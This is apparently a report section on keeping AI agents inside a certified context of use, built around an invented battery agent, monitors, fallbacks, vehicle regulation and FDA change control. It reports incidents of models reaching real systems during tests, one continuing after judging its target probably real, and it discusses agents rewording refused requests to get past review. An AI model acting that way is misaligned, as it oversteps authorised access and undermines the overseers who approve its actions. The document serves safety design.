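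To get the overall risk below 1 in 10,000, the owner has to divide the tolerance between the terms. One division that works is a certified rate of 1 in 20,000, exits in 0.1 per cent of dispatches, and 4 per cent of exits missed, which gives about 1 in 11,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most 4 per cent would take 74 staged exits, all detected. Ordinary logs can't supply this evidence because a missed exit looks like a normal dispatch in them. The staged exits must also resemble real ones, which the engineers can arrange more easily for hot weather than for conditions they didn't foresee.

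The assumption that every missed exit causes harm is deliberately pessimistic, since most dispatches at 36 °C would probably do no damage. If only one missed exit in ten caused harm, the bound would fall to about 2 in 10,000. But that rate describes what happens outside the context, so the engineers would need to support it with a bound on growing errors or with physics that still holds there. An owner who holds that the credibility claim lapses after an exit has to keep assuming that every missed exit causes harm.

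Length matters as well. If each step of a task has a 0.1 per cent chance of an exit, independently of the others, the chance of at least one exit in 500 steps is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for the battery's 48 steps. With one exit in ten missed, a task of 500 steps has almost a 4 per cent chance that its first exit goes unnoticed and the agent carries on. Keeping the chance of an exit down to 1 per cent over 500 steps would take a rate of about 1 in 50,000 per step. In practice exits tend to cluster, for instance in a heatwave, so some tasks will be much more exposed than others.

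### What a fallback has to guarantee

The table assumes that the fallback is safe 999 times out of 1,000. Engineers have a standard design for achieving this, the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It allows a system to use complex control software that nobody has proved safe. The complex controller runs the system while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by, and a switch selects between them based on the system's state.

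The switch must hand over while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers call the states where this is possible the *recoverable region*. Its edge lies well inside the safety limit because the system keeps changing while the switch acts. For the invented battery, the simple controller lets the cells rest. Suppose that heat from the core can warm a cell's surface by another 2 °C after the current stops, and that the sensors can read 2 °C too low. Between two readings five minutes apart, the cells can warm by a further 1 °C at full power without cooling, according to the energy calculation. The switch must therefore act at a reading of

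45 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 40 °C

or lower, to allow for uneven heating. A switch that waits until the reading is 44 °C hands over a battery that resting can no longer save.

In a Simplex design, the fallback is a second system with its own context of use, which has to be wider than the world model's because the fallback runs when the heat is extreme or the cooling has failed. Engineers who have tested resting the battery only in mild weather have no evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure. Resting the battery can also cause the other harm in the statement. If the battery is supplying 40 MW and stops at once, the voltage on the feeder may drop by more than 5 per cent. The simple controller may therefore have to reduce the power over several minutes while the cells go on heating.

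Carmakers deal with the same delay under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. These systems may operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the conditions for automatic driving end, the car signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing to a standstill with the hazard lights on.

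Unless something has failed severely, the car must wait at least 10 seconds for the driver before it begins the manoeuvre. It should then aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From a steady 130 km/h, it travels about 361 metres during a 10-second wait and 163 metres while braking. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead so that the car can stop in time. Similarly, if the temperature is forecast to pass 35 °C at three o'clock, the agent should have the battery at rest before then.

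An unplanned event, such as sudden bad weather, leaves no such margin. The car requests a driver takeover when it detects the event and keeps driving itself in the meantime. So even a well-designed fallback needs the main system to work briefly after an exit, and the manufacturer needs evidence that it can.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria and to monitor how their vehicles perform on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new one.

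### Actions that a fallback can't undo

Stopping a car removes the speed that made it dangerous, but many of an agent's actions have effects that remain after the agent stops. If the invented agent could place market orders and sold 40 MW for six o'clock, and the monitor then found that the model had the feeder in the wrong arrangement, resting the battery would leave the sale in place and cause the owner to fail to deliver. Nor could the agent easily take back an email that had persuaded the grid operator to let a generator shut down.

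Detecting an exit only after an irreversible action does not lower the calculated risk, so the miss rate is in effect 100 per cent. If exits occur in 1 per cent of actions, the bound rises from 1.1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, however good the monitor and the fallback are. A designer can sometimes restore the benefit of a fallback by delaying the irreversible part. For example, if orders wait in a queue for ten minutes before they go to the market, an alarm during those minutes can still stop them. Without such a delay, all the protection has to come before the action.

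Stopping partway through a sequence can also be harmful even when each step is harmless. Suppose a maintenance program drains the coolant from one half of the battery and then refills it. A fallback that freezes everything between the two steps leaves half of the cells without cooling. For such a sequence, the designer has to decide beforehand where the system may stop and what it should do if an exit happens anywhere else.

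### Returning to the context

By seven in the evening it may be 33 °C outside again, within the limits in *E*, but the battery may still be outside its context. Its starting state must also lie in *S*, and the hot afternoon may have changed that state. The cells may still be warm inside, or a cooling unit may have tripped. Any cells that went above 45 °C may have aged in a way that the three-year limit in the statement doesn't capture.

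The world model is a poor source for this check because it infers the hidden parts of the state from a history that now includes hours outside the context of use. If it underestimated the heating in the afternoon, it will probably also underestimate the heat left in the core. A ModelPlex guarantee also ends at the first break in its series of matching observations, and somebody then has to establish a safe starting state again.

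So the system should measure the state again and restart the model from those measurements. This could mean resting the battery until its surface temperature has been steady for an hour, testing each cooling unit, and asking the grid operator to confirm how the feeder is arranged. If the cells no longer cool at their usual rate, the battery has changed and the old validation may not apply.

Under UN Regulation 157, the car's system switches off after a minimum risk manoeuvre and can't come on again until someone restarts the engine. The driver must then activate it deliberately, and it will start only if a list of conditions holds, including a successful self-check and a suitable road. Under a similar rule, an owner who had to restart the battery by hand after every warm afternoon would soon look for a way around it. A reasonable compromise is to let the system restart by itself after an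 exit that the forecast predicted and the measurements explain, and to require a person to restart it after any other exit.

### When the system was never inside its context

Everything so far assumes that the system starts inside its context of use and leaves it later. The system can also be outside from the first step if one of the stated conditions was never true.

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, disclosed that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to take place in isolated simulations, and the instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In most cases the models acted on "a false belief about whether the environment was real", according to the disclosure as quoted in Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude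 AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved in the incidents, according to Hamit (2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The company regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of incident, in which its models exploited an unknown vulnerability to break through a boundary and get online, whereas Anthropic's tests had no such boundary.

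These tests show how a false entry under *E*, here "no connection to the internet", can go unnoticed. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations did not know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them. The tests provide no evidence of how often a certified world model fails, because nobody had certified one for them or used one to license actions.

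The models' own judgement was an unreliable safeguard. One stopped when it concluded that it had reached a real system, but another carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, in some runs reasoning that the organisation must be part of the exercise. An agent that has been given a description of its environment can interpret contrary evidence to fit it, so a designer shouldn't count on the agent to notice that the description is wrong. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each run, and cancelled the run if it got through, would have directly tested the assumption that the environment was isolated.

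A false condition also changes the risk calculation. The figure of 1 per cent applies when exits are occasional among many normal dispatches. If the site plan for the invented battery shows the wrong switch closed on the feeder, every dispatch is an exit, and the monitor may miss all of them because it uses the same plan. With *e* and *m* both at 100 per cent, the formula gives a bound of 1, which does not limit the risk. The engineers should therefore check each condition in *E* against the equipment on site before the first dispatch, starting with the ones they copied from a drawing.

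## Extending the context to new tasks and renewing it after change

Even if every condition in the statement holds at first, the statement will need changes later, because the owner will want the agent to do more and the equipment will age. Suppose the agent in the invented example asks to control the cooling units, which normally keep the air around the cells at 22 °C. It would cool the air to 16 °C before the evening, when electricity is expensive, so that the battery can run harder then, and let the air warm to 28 °C overnight to save electricity.

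The statement excludes changes to the cooling. The designer should treat the proposal as a request to change the context, and the agent should stay within the existing context until somebody has decided on the request.

### A procedure for change requests

The same five steps work for any new kind of task:

1. State the new question by filling in the six-part template for the task.
2. Compare each entry with the accepted context.
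3. List the evidence that is missing.
4. Run a limited trial, with pass marks written down beforehand.
5. Accept the request, narrow it or refuse it.

For the cooling request, the horizon and the tolerance stay the same. The other four entries change:

| Part | Accepted context | Request | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, *A* | Power schedules of 48 steps | The same, plus an air temperature from 16 to 28 °C for each step | Accuracy of the model when the air temperature varies |
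| Starting states, *S* | Cooling at standard settings | Air anywhere from 16 to 28 °C | Tests that start with cold air and with warm air |
| Conditions, *E* | Outdoor temperature from −5 to 35 °C | The same, plus a limit on humidity | Humidity readings near the cells |
| Harm, *Q* | Hot cells or abnormal voltage | The same, plus water on electrical parts | All of it, since the model doesn't predict water |

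The last row matters most because the request creates a harm that the old context didn't have to cover. Air at 25 °C and 60 per cent relative humidity deposits water on any surface colder than about 16.7 °C, so cooling to 16 °C could wet the electrical parts. Comparing only the temperature ranges would not have revealed this.

Engineers can reuse most of their measurements of how much heat the cells produce at each power level. But if the network has never taken air temperature as an input, they have to retrain it, so the request also involves a new version of the model.

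The trial must be safe even if the model is wrong. The engineers could run it on the enclosed modules, with an independent cut-off and somebody watching. A short trial can expose a bad model, but the engineers still need physics, worst-case tests and independent protection to justify the figure of 1 in 10,000.

If the model predicts cell temperatures well when the air is between 20 and 26 °C but underestimates them outside that range, the designer could approve it for that range only. A separate rule that keeps the coldest surface 2 °C above the dew point would guard against condensation without using the world model.

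### When a narrower context is sound

According to ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the drafting of the V&V 40 standard, engineers who can't achieve their credibility plan might need to redefine the context of use. A new context changes the model risk, and therefore how strong the evidence has to be. Engineers can instead keep the context and improve the model or the evidence, as CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, recommends when a model doesn't meet the requirements of its context.

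Redefining the context of use is sound when the engineers have a reason for the new boundary that doesn't depend on which tests failed. If the cooling units switch off at 37 °C, a limit below 37 °C makes sense whatever the test results. The system must also be able to enforce the new boundary, and the owner needs another way to handle the cases that the boundary excludes.

Without such a reason, engineers may be choosing the boundary to fit the evidence they have. Suppose they run 400 trials, ten in each of 40 combinations of weather and power, and the true harm rate is 1 in 50 in every combination. They should expect about eight harmful events. If these fall in eight different combinations and the engineers exclude all eight, 320 trials remain, none with harm. By the usual formula, this appears to support a harm rate below 1 in 107, but the true rate is still 1 in 50. In 320 new trials of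 the remaining combinations, they should expect about six harmful events. Engineers who use test results to choose a boundary therefore need new results to validate it.

An owner can also misuse redefinition to make the model's influence look lower than it is. For example, the owner might describe the model as advisory and have an operator confirm each dispatch. If the operator has no other information and always confirms, the decision still rests entirely on the model. Removing voltage from *Q* because the model predicts it badly would be just as misleading, because the feeder would be in as much danger as before.

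### Changes that reopen an accepted context

A context can also need review when nobody has asked for a new task. Four kinds of change should reopen it:

- A new version of the world model. Engineers can replay recorded dispatches through the new network and compare its predictions with the old measurements. This is cheap, but it is only an independent test if the developers kept those records out of the new network's training data.
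- A stronger agent, for which the old limit on search effort no longer gives the same protection.
- New tools. An agent that gains access to the site's maintenance program may be able to change conditions that the statement treats as fixed.
- An environment that the agent's own actions have altered. If the battery steadies the feeder's voltage for a year, the grid operator may connect more solar panels there, and the engineers' tests would then describe a feeder that no longer exists.

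The last kind is the easiest to miss because it has no version number or release date. The statement should therefore have an expiry date and measurements that trigger an earlier review.

Small changes can also add up. If each new model can be up to 0.2 °C less accurate than the previous one and still pass the comparison, ten updates could add 2 °C of error. Engineers should compare each version with the one they originally accepted, as well as with the previous one.

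### Maintaining credibility over a model's life

The FDA's 2025 draft on AI in drug development covers *life cycle maintenance*, which means managing changes to a model so that it remains fit for its context of use. The FDA usually assesses results that a model produced at one point in time, from fixed data. But a model may stay in use for as long as the manufacturer makes a drug, and its performance can deteriorate as its inputs change. Some models also adapt without human intervention, and the FDA tells sponsors to anticipate this.

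Manufacturers should monitor a model's performance continually, with more oversight for higher-risk models. Their plans should specify which performance measures they will check, how often, and what will trigger a retest. After a change, they may have to repeat some steps of the credibility plan, including retraining and retesting. They should also report to the FDA changes that affect the model's performance, as regulations require. In their marketing application, manufacturers can propose which later changes they may make without asking first.

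For the invented battery, such a plan might require a retest if the model's average error over 30 dispatches exceeds 0.5 °C, or if any single error exceeds 1 °C. The second trigger is useful because one large underestimate can be dangerous even when the average error is within its limit.

This section of the draft covers keeping a model adequate for a context that stays the same. A new task changes the question of interest, so it goes back to the first of the draft's seven steps.

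### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a more developed way to agree on changes to medical devices beforehand. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

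A plan has three parts. The first describes each change. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release the update. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists criteria for returning to an earlier version among the update procedures. The third part assesses the benefits and risks, and must cover the changes both individually and in combination (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

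In an earlier edition of the guidance, from December 2024, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Three of the agency's hypothetical examples show where the boundary lies:

| Device software | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
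| Skin lesion analysis | Adding phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Adding a thermal camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the first example, the sensitivity margin is relative to the original device, which prevents a series of small losses from adding up.

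### Could a plan cover an agent's future tasks?

The plan in the skin lesion example describes a class of phones and a test that each new phone must pass, so the designer doesn't have to name every phone. A plan for the invented battery could similarly let the agent control more batteries with the same type of cell, if each one passes a fixed set of heating tests. It could also let the outdoor limit rise from 35 to 38 °C in steps of one degree, with new hot-weather tests before each step.

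The patient monitor example is closer to the case of a general agent. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the software can now predict instability in advance. The FDA would still require a new submission, because the plan doesn't specify any method for testing that ability. The same reasoning applies to an agent that turns out to be good at negotiating with factories. Its new ability is a reason to open a change request, but it doesn't show that the world model can predict the results of a negotiation.

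The FDA also says that most changes to a device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, would be difficult to assess in advance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* reports a similar limit for devices generally. Under the draft, changes that need new clinical data or add a new patient population usually don't belong in a predetermined change control plan.

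A designer would not get around this by asking for approval of a general procedure, such as the five steps above, instead of particular changes. A reviewer could reasonably judge whether the procedure is good, but would be approving a way to investigate tasks before anyone knows what the investigations will find, so somebody would still have to decide each request. Under the FDA's guidance, each planned change must be linked to a specific performance test, and nobody can write that test for an unknown task.

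Advance approval therefore works for variations on a known task, but new kinds of task still need ordinary review. The guidance also allows automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. For an agent, software could apply a listed change once the tests pass, but it shouldn't be able to add a change to the list. The FDA generally expects a new submission when a manufacturer modifies the plan itself.

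### What reviewing every request would cost

Suppose a company runs a general agent that proposes 40 new task types a week, and each review takes 20 hours. These figures are invented, but they show the scale of the problem:

40 × 20 = 800 reviewer hours a week

The company needs 20 full-time reviewers if each spends 40 hours a week on reviews. If meetings, training and holidays leave only 30 hours a week for reviews, it needs 27. With 15 reviewers working the full 40 hours, the company could decide 30 requests a week, and the backlog would grow by 10 a week. After a year, 520 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 17 weeks for a reviewer.

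The hypothetical agent would produce 500 requests in 12.5 weeks. By January 2025, the FDA had counted about 500 drug submissions with AI components, received over about nine years. A drug submission is much more work than one of these requests, but even a large regulator isn't set up to examine new contexts as fast as an agent could propose them.

Grouping similar tasks saves the most time. If the 40 task types belong to eight families, and reviewers spend 30 hours on each family and two hours confirming that each task belongs, the total falls to 320 hours, or work for eight reviewers. If six of the eight families already have an accepted context, the total falls to 140 hours, or work for three and a half reviewers. However, an unusual task might then get only a two-hour check. Reviewers should therefore define families by the means their tasks use rather than by their aims, as with the set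 *A*, and check that the same evidence applies to every member.

Reusing evidence helps for the same reason, but measurements of the battery stay useful longer than comparisons with the model. A record of how quickly the cells heat up is useful until the cells change. Engineers have to repeat any comparison between that record and the model's predictions whenever the model changes.

A fault in shared evidence can also affect every context that relies on it. If 30 contexts rely on measurements from one badly calibrated thermometer, all 30 may be wrong. The company needs a register of which contexts depend on which evidence, so that it can suspend the affected ones when it discovers a fault. The FDA's change control plans include a similar table, which traces each change to the methods supporting it.

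Software can do part of the review by checking that a request is complete, comparing its ranges with the accepted context and rerunning stored tests. Deciding whether the request has left out a harm is much harder to automate. Suppose software accepts 90 per cent of the 2,080 requests a year without human review, and 1 in 100 of those acceptances is wrong. The company would then accept about 19 faulty contexts a year, each of which could permit thousands of actions.

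Reviewers could audit a random 5 per cent of the automatic acceptances, about 94 a year, which would take roughly one full-time person. Even if the audits were perfect, there would be a 39 per cent chance of finding none of the faulty contexts. The company should therefore audit high-consequence tasks more heavily, or not accept them automatically.

### When the agent writes its own context

Letting the agent write the new statement takes the least work, since the agent already knows what it plans to do. But it can then shape the question to suit its plan, even without intending to deceive. If it doesn't know that cold surfaces collect water, it will leave condensation out of *Q*. If it can keep rewording a refused request until one version passes, it is in effect searching for errors in the review, so resubmitted requests need a limit, as resubmitted schedules do.

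A second AI model adds little protection if it overlooks the same harms as the first. Suppose the author of a statement overlooks 10 per cent of the relevant harms. If a reviewer independently overlooks 10 per cent as well, together they miss 1 per cent. But if the reviewer is a similar model that overlooks 80 per cent of the harms the author missed, together they miss 8 per cent.

The agent can still help with a request by describing the proposed actions, finding old measurements and suggesting tests. A person who doesn't benefit from the task's approval should decide which harms count, how much risk is tolerable and what result the trial must achieve. The reviewers should also list possible harms before they read the agent's draft, because omissions are easy to overlook in a tidy list.

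The company can measure whether this works. When people and a model work as a team, the FDA's draft recommends evaluating their joint performance instead of the model's alone. The company could likewise test its reviews by planting known omissions in some requests and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 17 of 20 when they start from a blank template but only 12 of 20 when they start from the agent's draft, the drafts are making the reviews less reliable, and the company should withhold the drafts until the reviewers have finished their own lists.
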